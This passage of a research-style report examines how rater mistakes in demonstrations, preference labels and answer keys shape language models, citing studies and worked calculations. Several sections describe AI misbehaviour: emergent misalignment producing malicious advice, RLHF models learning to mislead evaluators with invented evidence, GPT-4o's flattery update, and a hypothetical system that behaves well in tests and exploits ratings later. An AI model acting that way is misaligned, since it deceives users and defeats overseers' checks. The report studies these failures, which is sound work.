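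Theory also gives developers reason not to count on a capable model to overcome its raters' errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's accuracy that depend on the quality of the teacher, and also warns that too much training makes the student fit the teacher's mistakes. *Trust Functions* (2026), which proposes learning which of a teacher's labels to trust, cites earlier work in which confident wrong labels did far more damage when the test questions differed from the training questions.

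### Replacing bad demonstrations

Developers usually follow supervised fine-tuning with training on preference labels, which might be expected to correct mistakes the model learned from demonstrations. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, tested what happens when both the demonstrations and the preference labels are unreliable. They had small models write the demonstrations for larger ones, in school mathematics, database queries and general instructions. A second small model, trained to tell correct answers from worse ones, provided the preference labels.

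Larger models fine-tuned only on these demonstrations outperformed the small models that had taught them, but fell well short of the same larger models trained on correct demonstrations.

The researchers then compared two uses of the unreliable comparisons. The usual one was direct preference optimization, which trains the model on the comparisons. The alternative, which they call iterative label refinement, uses the comparisons to repair the demonstrations:

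1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and train a separate model on each.
2. Have each model write new answers to the questions in the half it hasn't seen. On questions from its own half, it would tend to repeat the mistakes it had memorised.
3. Ask the rater, here the small model, to choose between the original demonstration and the new answer.
4. Replace the original where the rater prefers the new answer, but change no more than 15% of the dataset at a time, starting with the choices the rater is surest of.
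5. Train a fresh model on the repaired dataset, and repeat.

On the mathematics problems, with a 2-billion-parameter model teaching one of 7 billion, preference training made the student slightly worse with each round, while repairing the data mostly improved it:

| Round | Preference training | Repairing demonstrations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 35.9% | 36.5% |
| 2 | 35.2% | 37.4% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 38.5% |
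| 4 | 34.1% | 37.9% |

The gains are modest, but repairing the data also gave better results in the other three settings. Preference training helped when the comparisons were reliable, so the method itself was not the problem. The method includes a penalty for moving far from the fine-tuned model. A strong penalty kept the student close to the errors it had learned from the demonstrations, and a weak one let it learn the errors in the comparisons. Three variants designed to tolerate wrong comparisons still finished between 33.9% and 35.3%, perhaps because they assume that mistakes are random, and these were systematic.

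The repair depended on the comparisons. When Ye and colleagues replaced demonstrations with the models' answers without asking the rater, performance fell on every task. A rater needn't be very good to help, but must be right more often than wrong. Suppose the demonstration is wrong and the new answer right for 100 questions, and the reverse is true for 60 others. A rater who picks the right answer 70% of the time will fix 70 demonstrations and spoil 18. If the raters share a misconception about these questions and pick the right answer only 30% of the time, they will fix 30 and spoil 42. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) similarly concludes from mathematical analysis that corrected labels are better than the originals but can keep a bias that further correction does not remove.

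Ye and colleagues also tried their method with people. Online workers wrote answers to 1,000 instructions, with one to two minutes for each and no outside sources. One worker was asked to explain a random forest, which is a machine-learning method, but described a natural forest that doesn't appear on maps. Another worker later replaced this answer with a model's correct explanation. In each of two rounds, workers preferred the model's answer to the human one, with at least moderate confidence, for more than 20% of the questions.

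The repaired data again produced a better model than preference training did. However, GPT-4o judged the results, and the workers' answers were shorter than typical GPT-4 answers, so part of the improvement may reflect GPT-4o's bias toward longer answers. Time pressure and ignorance also cause different mistakes. A hurried worker can often recognise the better answer when they see it, whereas someone who believes the limit is 6 grams will keep the wrong demonstration.

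### Whether the harm spreads to other topics

In several experiments since 2025, training a model on wrong answers about one subject made it behave badly on others. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues first reported it after they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code and found that it gave malicious replies to unrelated questions.

Training on ordinary bad advice has the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For every question, it wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and asked them 44 questions that might draw out bad behaviour. When asked for quick ways to make money,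 a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models trained on the correct answers showed no such behaviour.

Subtly wrong answers did slightly more harm than obviously wrong ones. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, because models trained on the obvious errors gave more absurd replies, which were scored as incoherent instead of malicious.

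Wang and colleagues then mixed wrong answers with correct ones in datasets of 6,000 answers. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but in the programming data it appeared only when 75% of the code was insecure. They also measured a pattern of activity inside the models that they had linked to misalignment and that otherwise responds to the speech of morally dubious characters. This pattern was noticeably stronger when only 5% of the data was wrong, although the models still gave no malicious answers in the tests.

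That pattern suggests that fine-tuning on bad advice can strengthen a whole character along with the particular mistakes. During pre-training, a model learns to write in the voices of many kinds of people, including careless and malicious ones, who are more likely to give bad advice. When the researchers artificially strengthened the pattern in the original GPT-4o, the model became misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models made them behave better.

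The effect is also fairly easy to reverse. Fewer than 150 examples of secure code almost eliminated the malicious answers of a model trained on insecure code, and a similar number of correct health answers worked nearly as well. But good data on another subject can suppress the broad effect without correcting the original mistakes. The model retrained on health answers remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

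Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, varied the share of wrong answers more systematically, from 10% to 90%, in code, finance, health and law. Their results are hard to use because they describe them inconsistently. In the abstract, they report that 10% to 25% wrong data dramatically reduced performance but left moral behaviour intact. In the results section they call both effects insignificant, and in the discussion they describe a tenfold rise in dangerous and misaligned answers. Their charts show no noticeable misalignment for code, and in the other fields show it only above 75% wrong data. They also compared their models with the original GPT-4o instead of a model fine-tuned on entirely correct data, so they can't separate the harm of wrong answers from the effect of fine-tuning itself. Two of the three researchers work for Invisible Technologies, which sells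 training data and has an interest in the conclusion that quality matters.

More recently, *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reported the same effect in a model other than GPT-4o. Researchers fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. Before fine-tuning, more than 95% of its answers to the test questions were acceptable, and afterwards a substantial share were not. The model trained on career advice behaved worst on questions about safety and harm, which were closest to its training data, and less badly on everyday personal advice and questions about its views. The damage therefore spread beyond the training topic but was weaker on questions less similar to the training data.

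### How far this applies to honest mistakes

The wrong answers in these experiments probably have a stronger effect than raters' mistakes would. Wang and colleagues told a model to give wrong answers, and its answers were wrong throughout. A rater who misremembers the paracetamol limit usually still tells the reader to check the label and see a doctor after an overdose. If the explanation about characters is right, such an answer reads like a well-meaning person who got a number wrong, and training on it should do little to strengthen a malicious character. This is an inference, because the experiments did not compare honest mistakes with deliberate ones on the same questions.

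The shares of wrong data were also high. The 25% for health advice was a share of the whole fine-tuning set. In a general dataset, where health might be a twentieth of the material, wrong health advice would make up only 5% of the data even if every health answer were wrong. A company that fine-tunes a model only on medical demonstrations would reach 25% if a quarter of them were wrong. Wang and colleagues add that 25% is not a safe limit, because studies of deliberate data poisoning have changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares.

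They also fine-tuned models on ordinary data written by people, the test closest to normal practice. Broad misalignment appeared only when the model had become slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with. For most buyers, then, honest mistakes will probably cause wrong answers on the topics the raters got wrong, and are very unlikely to produce a generally malicious model.

A direct test of how wrong demonstrations affect a model would be affordable. A developer could have experts correct several thousand real demonstrations, then fine-tune one copy of a model on the originals and another on the corrected versions. The developer could then compare the two copies on the topics the demonstrations cover and on unrelated ones.

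### What to check first in a set of demonstrations

A checker with limited time should first look for a wrong answer that many raters give to the same kind of question. Suppose a set of 10,000 demonstrations contains 600 errors. Of these, 300 are scattered over 9,500 demonstrations on many subjects, and the other 300 repeat one superseded rule in the 500 demonstrations on that topic. At a low temperature, the scattered errors will largely disappear from the model's answers, but the model will give the superseded rule every time. Correcting 51 of those 300 demonstrations would make the current rule the more common answer, by 251 to 249. The checker should still correct all 300, because at a temperature of 1 the model would otherwise give the old rule about half the time.

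The checker can find such errors by grouping the demonstrations by topic and comparing the most common answer in each group with a current source. The checker should start with topics whose rules have changed recently and topics where all the raters had the same training. Answers that look unusual can be checked later, because most of them are the scattered mistakes that matter less.

The checker should review health, legal and safety advice next, because a wrong answer there can hurt someone and because health advice needed the smallest share of errors to change a model's wider behaviour. The checker should calculate the error rate separately for each of these subjects and for each dataset used on its own, since an overall average can hide a bad batch. Wang and colleagues suggest giving priority to data used near the end of training.

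Testing the trained model can reveal shared mistakes that the checker missed. The developer asks it questions with known answers, many times each at a temperature of 1 and once at a temperature near 0, and compares the error rates for each topic. If the error rate falls at the lower temperature, the mistakes were mostly scattered, but if it rises, the model has learned a wrong answer as its most likely answer. As with outdated knowledge, a test before fine-tuning helps to show whether the demonstrations caused the errors.

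## What wrong preference labels do to a model

A wrong preference label affects the main model less directly than a wrong demonstration does, because it acts through the reward model's scores. The harm depends on whether wrong labels only narrow the gap between the scores of a good answer and a bad one, or make the reward model score the bad answer higher.

### How flipped labels change the scores

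Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assigns each answer a reward, r, and assumes that the chance of someone preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If the rewards differ by 2.20, the response with the higher reward has a 90% chance. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

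Suppose that each label has the same chance, e, of ending up the wrong way round, whatever the answers contain. If raters truly prefer A with probability p, the share of labels favouring A will be (1 − e)p + e(1 − p), which simplifies to e + (1 − 2e)p. With a flip rate of 20%, the reward model sees the following:

| True preference for A | Share of labels for A | True reward gap | Fitted reward gap |
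| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 75% | 65% | 1.10 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

The better answer still scores higher in every row, as it would at any flip rate below 50%, but large gaps shrink more than small ones. However strongly raters prefer A, at least 20% of the labels will favour B, so the fitted gap can't exceed 1.39. The reward model therefore understates how much worse a dangerous answer is than a clumsy one.

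Random flips also increase the number of labels a developer needs to tell which answer people prefer. A flip rate of e multiplies the distance between the observed share and 50% by 1 − 2e, so the developer needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels. That is about 3 times as many at a flip rate of 20%, 6 times at 30%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%.

More labels don't help when the error is systematic. Suppose raters choose a fluent wrong answer over a plain right one 60% of the time. The fitted gap is then 0.41 in favour of the wrong answer. The wrong answer has a 63% chance of winning a majority with ten labels and a 97% chance with a hundred, so buying more labels from the same raters will make a developer more confident in the wrong result.

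The average flip rate of a dataset can be low even when raters usually prefer the wrong answer on some pairs. If informed raters would prefer the right answer on those pairs 90% of the time, but the actual raters prefer the wrong one 60% of the time, the flip rate there is 62.5%. If those pairs make up a tenth of the data and the flip rate elsewhere is 15%, the average is only about 20%.

### How much public preference data is wrong

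In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a program called Cleanlab to look for suspect labels in five public datasets. Cleanlab uses confident learning, which compares each label with a classifier's prediction.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Entries | Share flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.4% |
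| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

HH-RLHF contains comparisons that crowd workers made for Anthropic's early models. The table doesn't show that these workers made eleven times as many mistakes as HelpSteer's raters, because the two groups recorded different things. HelpSteer's raters scored each answer on a scale, so a classifier can sensibly predict the score from one answer. HH-RLHF records only which of two answers won, which depends on both answers. It has about 161,000 pairs, and the table lists almost exactly twice that many entries for it, so Pan and colleagues appear to have treated each answer separately as a winner or a loser.

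An answer that puts the paracetamol limit at 6 grams loses to one that says 4 and beats one that says 10. A classifier that sees only one of the two answers can't predict which one wins, so Cleanlab may flag a correct label. If the classifier had learned nothing, Cleanlab could flag close to half the labels, about the share it flagged in SHP. SHP's preferences are also inferred from votes on Reddit comments, not collected from paid raters.

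In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) had eight highly ranked reward models score both answers in each HH-RLHF pair, then counted how many models agreed with the human rater. None agreed on 7.1% of pairs, and one to three agreed on another 18.7%, so most of the models disagreed with the rater on just over a quarter of the data. That share was 39% for pairs judged on harmlessness and 21% for pairs judged on helpfulness.

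Yeh and colleagues then had three people review 160 of the pairs, with "both are good" and "both are bad" as extra options. Where all eight models and most of the reviewers contradicted the original label, the team classed 64% of the labels as clear mistakes. In one pair, someone asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the original rater preferred a reply that suggested asking the dog over one that suggested a bed and toys.

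If that 64% held for every pair on which no model agreed with the rater, clear mistakes of this kind would make up less than 5% of the dataset. This estimate leaves out mistakes that some of the models shared with the rater. Much of the remaining disagreement had other causes. When the three reviewers disagreed with one another, it was mostly because they had different tastes or criteria, or differed over how serious a fault was. Many harmlessness pairs contained two bad answers, such as two sets of workable tips for cheating in an exam, and raters had to choose one on the original form.

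The judging models also have faults. They learned from preference data themselves and may share a bias toward long or polished answers, so agreement among eight of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among eight independent judges. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) reports that 20% to 40% of the preference pairs in use are noisy, but many of the figures it collects are rates at which an AI judge or reward model disagreed with people. The quarter of HH-RLHF that the committee disputed is worth rechecking, but it is a poor estimate of the raters' error rate.

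### What happens when researchers add errors on purpose

Researchers can measure the effect of wrong labels only if they know the right ones. Gao and colleagues trained a large reward model on real preferences and treated its labels as correct. A smaller language model generated eight answers to each prompt, which were grouped into four pairs, and the reward model labeled the better answer in each pair. The researchers corrupted some of these labels and used them to train the small model with direct preference optimization. They then measured how often the reward model rated the trained model's answers above the original model's.

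Below a noise rate of 30%, each additional 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The number of labels needed to overcome random flips also rises slowly at first and then steeply. Training still helped slightly when 45% of the labels were wrong, but did harm at 50%, when the labels carried no information.

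Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of labeling error: random flips, flips that were more likely when the two answers were close in quality, and choices made by an imprecise copy of the reward model. All three did similar damage, and the researchers concluded that the rate of error matters more than the type. That conclusion is too broad, because they didn't test errors that make the worse answer more likely to be chosen. In all three versions, the better answer in any pair still had more than a 50% chance of being chosen.

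Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, tested labeling errors that depend on the answers being compared. They calculated a flip probability for each pair from features of its answers, such as their length, and reversed the label if the probability passed a threshold. On the HH Golden dataset, flipping 10% of the labels this way cut a small model's win rate against its version before training from 87% to 34%. On UltraFeedback, flipping the same share lowered the win rate only from 67% to 60%, and the win rate was still 64% when 40% of the labels were flipped.

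The researchers attribute the collapse on HH Golden to its preferred and rejected answers coming from visibly different sources, which makes a false pattern easier to learn. Their models and data differed from those of Gao and colleagues, so the two studies are only loosely comparable. Still, the comparison suggests that even a low error rate can do harm when the errors follow a rule.

People probably make more mistakes when two answers are alike. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) studied the effect of such mistakes in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, using simulated robots that learned to move from comparisons between short clips of their movements. When 40% of the labels were wrong, a walking robot scored 360 if the mistakes were on the most similar clips and 120 if they were random. Confusing two nearly identical movements does little harm because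 they deserve nearly the same reward.

Mistakes did more harm when they fell on pairs that were hard for the reward model to separate. With 30% of labels wrong, a running robot scored 182 when the mistakes fell on such pairs, compared with 473 when they were random. That difference is large, but the smaller ones in the study mean little because scores varied widely between the five runs of each experiment.

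Li and colleagues also used a small AI model as the judge in a pole-balancing task. It chose wrongly in 46% of comparisons, barely better than chance, and most of its errors involved almost identical images. The learner trained on its choices still scored −201, while one trained with the same share of random errors scored −2,237 (scores closer to zero are better). On a harder task, in which a robot arm had to push a football into a goal, learners failed with either kind of error.

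For chatbots, the harm from a rater's mistake depends on how the two responses are similar. A rater who can't choose between two equally good explanations does no harm by picking either. But two paragraphs about paracetamol can match word for word except that one gives the maximum daily dose as 4 grams and the other as 6. A rater is more likely to miss the error because the paragraphs are so similar, but it is just as serious.

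### Why optimisation finds the raters' blind spots

A reward model can score nearly every answer correctly and still train the main model to make mistakes, because training favours the answers with the highest scores. Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain a fluent mistake that the reward model scores above any correct answer. A user who gets one random answer has a 1% chance of seeing such a mistake. If the developer generates 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance rises to 15%, and with 100 answers it rises to 63%.

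Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, which developers limit with the penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned starting point. In theory, fully training a model against a penalty of strength β multiplies the odds of one answer over another by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their rewards. The fluent wrong answer has a reward advantage of 0.41. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, after training it will give the wrong one 60% of the time when β is 1, 69% when β is 0.5 and 98% when β is 0.1.

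Weakening the penalty has the opposite effect when the wrong labels are random flips. In the earlier example, random flips left the better answer ahead by 1.05, so the model gives the worse answer 26% of the time when β is 1 and almost never when β is 0.1. Weakening the penalty therefore works much like lowering the temperature of a model trained on demonstrations, in that it removes scattered mistakes but reinforces the ones raters share.

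*Learning to summarize from human feedback* describes what happened when OpenAI's researchers weakened the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. As the model moved further away, the reward model's scores kept rising, but people liked the summaries more at first and then less.

Eli Tyre describes the process as a form of selection in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue with another researcher. Training makes a type of misleading answer less likely when raters catch it and more likely when they miss it. Over time, the misleading answers that remain are the ones raters can't detect. Tyre adds that collecting all the ratings in advance doesn't avoid this, because the model can then exploit the reward model's mistakes instead of the rater's.

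*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) used RLHF to train models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Paid evaluators had a few minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. They approved more of the models' answers after RLHF, although the models had become no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that the evaluators accepted rose by around 20 percentage points on both tasks. Without being instructed to mislead anyone, the models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and to write faulty programs that were harder to check.

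Those models are now old, and the evaluators might have caught more mistakes with more time. The same mechanism later affected a widely used product, whose users, like paid raters, rewarded answers that pleased them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. The company said a new reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

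### Yudkowsky's argument and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), draws a much more drastic conclusion from raters' errors. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* is his 2022 list of reasons to expect that advanced AI would kill everyone, and its twentieth point runs roughly as follows:

1. Human raters make regular errors, which someone could describe briefly and predict.
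2. The most accurate model of their ratings therefore includes the errors. This is a fact about the ratings, so a more capable learner won't avoid it.
3. Such a model correctly predicts that raters will give higher scores in situations that cause them to err.
4. A system that perfectly learned and perfectly maximised those ratings would kill the raters.

Plenty of evidence shows that raters err in regular ways, such as favouring long answers or overlooking a missing warning. A comment on the dialogue gives a moral example. When asked how much society should spend to save one child from leukaemia, many people will say that no cost is too high, which can't work as a policy.

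Learning systems can cope with many bad labels, but this depends on the right answer being the most common. Image classifiers can learn to recognise handwritten digits even when each correct label comes with twenty random ones. A random label is correct a tenth of the time, so on average the right digit gets three of the 21 labels and each wrong digit gets two. When raters share an error, a wrong answer can become the most common label.

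A better objection to the second step is that a model may not learn the ratings perfectly. The strong models that Burns and colleagues trained often outperformed their weak teachers, but barely outperformed them when the teachers' errors were easy to imitate. Yudkowsky's argument concerns errors of that kind.

The dialogue is mainly about the last step. Tyre asks why a reward model that is slightly wrong in a predictable direction should be catastrophic, when it might only lose some value where it is wrong. The other researcher agrees that small errors are harmless if the model is roughly right everywhere. The danger is in situations where ratings are wildly wrong, which a powerful system could seek out or create. For example, if high ratings depended on what people saw in a few snapshots of the world, the system could arrange those scenes and neglect everything else.

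Tyre replies that raters would punish any such scheme if they saw it in training, and that a model might learn a simple aversion to harming people before it understood how it was rated. The other researcher answers that whenever good behaviour and high ratings differ during training, the model is rewarded more for pursuing the ratings. A system that understood its situation could avoid the scheme in tests, where the scheme would lower the real ratings, and carry it out later, when it would raise them. Tyre finds this plausible but places limited weight on any argument about what superintelligent systems will be like, partly because GPT-4 had seemed more like a collection of rules of thumb than a planner with one goal.

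The researchers also note that the twentieth point describes what would happen if an AI maximised ratings, but leaves open whether training on ratings would produce an AI that tries to maximise them. According to another comment, people who are relaxed about the problem tend to imagine systems like ChatGPT, while those who are alarmed imagine much stronger optimisation.

Even very strong optimisation of a flawed score doesn't always end badly. One commenter cites theorems they proved with Drake Thomas, which treat the score as true value plus an error. If the two are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread, then on average half of an unusually high score is real value. If the error has twice the spread, the share falls to a fifth. But if extreme errors are much more common than extreme value, the highest scores consist almost entirely of error. A second commenter objects that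 independence is unrealistic, because a learned reward model may not reliably track true value in situations unlike its training data.

A more practical approach is to have people label a small set of examples with extreme care, and to develop methods that help a reward model generalise correctly from them. This makes the labels more accurate, but the model could still learn either "this answer is true" or "careful raters would call this answer true", because the two agree on every training example if the raters made no mistakes.

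Yudkowsky claims that researchers are not on course to solve these problems in time, on the first attempt that matters, but he doesn't say the problems are impossible to solve. Evidence from current models supports the steps in his argument about learning and exploiting raters' errors, and those steps matter to anyone who buys labels. The further step to human extinction depends on how systems more capable than today's would pursue their goals, which the experiments on preference labels can't settle.

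### Training methods that allow for errors

If a developer knows how often labels flip, it can build the rate into training. The penalty for each label changes from −log p to −log((1 − e)p + e(1 − p)), where p is the reward model's probability for the recorded choice and e is the flip rate. If the flip rate is 20% and 74% of labels favour an answer, training will recover the true preference of 90% and restore the reward gap to 2.20. If the developer assumes a flip rate of 10% instead, training will produce an estimate of 80% and a gap of 1.39.

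Correcting for random label flips makes systematic errors worse, because the correction treats minority labels as more likely to be mistakes even when they are right. When 60% of labels favour the fluent wrong answer, a method that assumes 20% random flips infers a true preference of 67%, and the wrong answer's advantage in log-odds grows from 0.41 to 0.69.

Soft labels are a more cautious option. In label smoothing, the developer trains the reward model to predict each recorded choice with a probability of, say, 80% instead of 100%. Training then stops pushing the score gap between two answers beyond 1.39, which makes the model less likely to distort its scores to fit an implausible label. If several raters have judged the same pair, the developer can use their actual split as the target, so a vote of three to two counts as 60%, whereas a majority vote would count it as 100%. With both methods,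 the target still favors the answer that the rater or the majority chose.

Xu and colleagues compared label smoothing and another method that assumes one flip rate for the whole dataset with ordinary direct preference optimization. They trained two larger models on data in which 40% of the labels had flipped according to features of the answers:

| Method | Win rate, Llama 3.1 8B | Win rate, Mistral 7B |
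| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 56.1% | 35.4% |
| Label smoothing | 56.1% | 34.6% |
| Correction for one flip rate | 55.9% | 36.7% |
| Separate flip rate for each pair | 68.5% | 59.0% |

The last row shows the researchers' own method, which uses features such as the answers' length to estimate how likely each label is to be wrong. It had an advantage in this test because the researchers used the same kind of features to decide which labels to flip. When they trained a smaller model on UltraFeedback without adding errors, their method did no better than ordinary training (66.9% against 67.0%).

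Filtering removes suspect labels before or during training. Gao and colleagues found that it helped when errors were concentrated on close pairs, even though the best setting discarded more than half the data. Filtering did not help against random flips, which are as common among clear-cut pairs as among close ones. Their filter used scores from the reward model that defined the correct labels in their experiment, and real developers have no such model.

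Yeh and colleagues cleaned HH-RLHF with their committee of eight reward models. They reversed the labels that all eight models disagreed with, removed the harmlessness pairs on which only one to three models agreed with the rater, and kept the other disagreements because many reflected taste. A model trained on the cleaned data won or tied 77 of 100 comparisons with one trained on the original. GPT-4o judged the comparisons and may share some of the committee's preferences, so the result doesn't necessarily show an improvement that the raters' employer would want.

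Pan and colleagues built a filter into the training itself. It compares each label with the reward model's scores for similar answers and ignores the labels that fit worst. When they flipped a fifth of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, the method cut the reward model's average squared error from 0.089 to 0.057. Language models trained with these rewards also improved, though by less. On a standard set of harmful requests, one model's share of safe replies rose from 72.7% to 74.5%.

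Filters of this kind rely on wrong labels looking out of place among their neighbours. If most raters approve answers that omit the warning about cold remedies, their labels will be consistent with each other, and the filter may discard the only correct label, which came from the pharmacist who objected. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method could fail when errors imitate a consistent pattern, but they mention this only for deliberate attacks.

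In robot experiments, Li and colleagues found that filters designed for random errors performed poorly on other kinds of error. On the running task, they compared a leading filter with three methods that were not designed to remove errors, and the filter came first in only 6% of comparisons. A method picked at random would have come first 25% of the time.

A different remedy is to model what each rater was able to judge. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the Bradley–Terry model for how closely a rater's choices can be expected to match their true preferences, given gaps in their knowledge and judgement. In a test where raters were likely to be unreliable, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy than models trained with existing methods did.

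This can succeed where the other methods fail. Suppose pharmacists supply 20% of the labels on a set of drug questions and choose the right answer 90% of the time. Generalists supply the rest and choose the fluent wrong answer 72.5% of the time. Overall, the wrong answer gets 60% of the labels, so ordinary training scores it higher. If training accounts for which raters could judge the dose, the model can learn about doses from the pharmacists and style from the generalists, and score the right answer higher by 2.20 in log-odds.

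To know which raters could judge which answers, the developer has to record the subjects each rater was tested on and whether they looked anything up. The method also needs some raters who know the answer. If no rater knows that cold remedies contain paracetamol, adjusting their labels won't reveal it.

A developer can check for the most damaging errors before using a reward model. Experts write 200 pairs in which the right answer is plainly written and the wrong one is fluent, and another 200 in which the right answer is the fluent one. If the reward model picks the right answer 95% of the time when it is fluent but only 40% of the time when it is plain, it is rewarding style, and the developer should fix the labels before using it to train a model. Once reinforcement learning has begun, experts should regularly check a sample of the highest-scoring answers, because mistakes the raters missed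 will accumulate there.

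## What wrong answer keys do to a model

An answer key is usually a single judgement, so no other rater can outvote a mistake in it. Audits have found many such mistakes, even in questions written by experts. The harm a wrong key does depends largely on whether the model ever gives the same wrong answer.

### How one wrong key changes the marks

Most of the research on wrong keys uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares a model's attempts at a question with one another:

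1. The model makes a group of attempts at the question, often 16.
2. Software gives each attempt a reward of 1 if its answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The algorithm turns each reward into an advantage, which is the reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to its size.

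Suppose the key for the paracetamol question wrongly lists 6 grams, and the model answers 4 grams in all 16 attempts. Every reward is 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from those attempts.

Now suppose the model answers 6 grams in one of its 16 attempts. The average reward is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is 0.242, so that attempt receives an advantage of (1 − 0.0625)/0.242, or about 3.9. The other fifteen attempts, which are all correct, receive about −0.26 each.

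| Attempts that match the key | Advantage of each match | Advantage of each other attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 0 or 16 | 0 | 0 |

When the answer key is wrong, training gives the most weight to mistakes the model hardly ever makes, because rare matches with the key get the largest advantage. That rule makes sense when the key is correct, since a rare success on a hard question is worth learning from.

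*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong label active if the model has some chance of producing it and inactive if it has none. In practice this is a matter of degree, because a language model gives almost any answer some tiny probability. If the model gives the key's wrong answer in 0.1% of attempts, a group of 16 attempts will contain a match 1.6% of the time. This rises to 15% if the model gives that answer in 1% of attempts, and to 81% at 10%. Each match also makes later matches more likely.

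Some mistakes in an answer key are therefore more dangerous than others. A random slip, such as an expert accidentally typing 47 grams, mostly wastes computing time because the model will almost never match it. Mistakes that many people share, such as an outdated limit or a popular misconception, probably appear in the model's pre-training text, so the model is much more likely to produce them and be rewarded for it.

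Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 800 maths questions and varied the share with wrong keys. For inactive errors, they used strings the model was unlikely to write. For active errors, they replaced the key during training with a wrong answer the model had just given. The table shows average scores on six maths tests and three tests of science and general knowledge. Before training, the model averaged 24.8 on the maths tests and 27.7 on the others.

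| Share of keys wrong | Maths, inactive | Maths, active | Other tests, inactive | Other tests, active |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 | 58.0 | 52.6 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 | 57.2 | 49.1 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 | 54.7 | 46.7 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 | 51.8 | 25.8 |

Active errors did more damage than inactive ones in every row, and at 90% they left the model worse than before training. But the small differences mean little. Going from 10% to 30% inactive errors lowered the maths score by 5.8 points, while going from 30% to 90% lowered it by only another 2.5, which suggests that chance affects individual runs a fair amount.

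### The dispute over how much error is tolerable

Some researchers have concluded that the accuracy of the keys hardly matters. Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model trained entirely on wrong keys scored within 5% of one trained on correct keys when tested on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. Lv and colleagues reported large gains when up to 40% of the rewards were flipped at random.

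Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) reached a more qualified conclusion in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* They trained Qwen and Llama models on maths, science and graph puzzles, usually with 2,048 questions. To corrupt a key, they replaced it with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% of the keys wrong, results in most settings stayed close to those with correct keys. Qwen models still improved in maths and science with 70% of the keys wrong. Llama models in those subjects, and Qwen models on the graph puzzles, got worse once half the keys were wrong.

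Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked a random sample of 20 of the supposedly wrong keys that Shao and colleagues had used and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, of which the original reference listed only one. In other cases, the checking software had failed to match a right answer written in a different form. Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem and GPT-5 compare the "wrong" keys with those lists. This removed 16.4% of the dataset and left 12,769 problems. They checked 100 of GPT-5's final decisions by hand and found no mistakes.

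Zhu and Kang then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the keys that were really wrong. Its accuracy was 9.0% lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct keys, and 10.0% and 8.5% lower on two sets of competition problems. Smaller shares of wrong keys did less damage, but Zhu and Kang found no safe level. Accuracy was still 1.5% lower on average when 10% of the keys were wrong.

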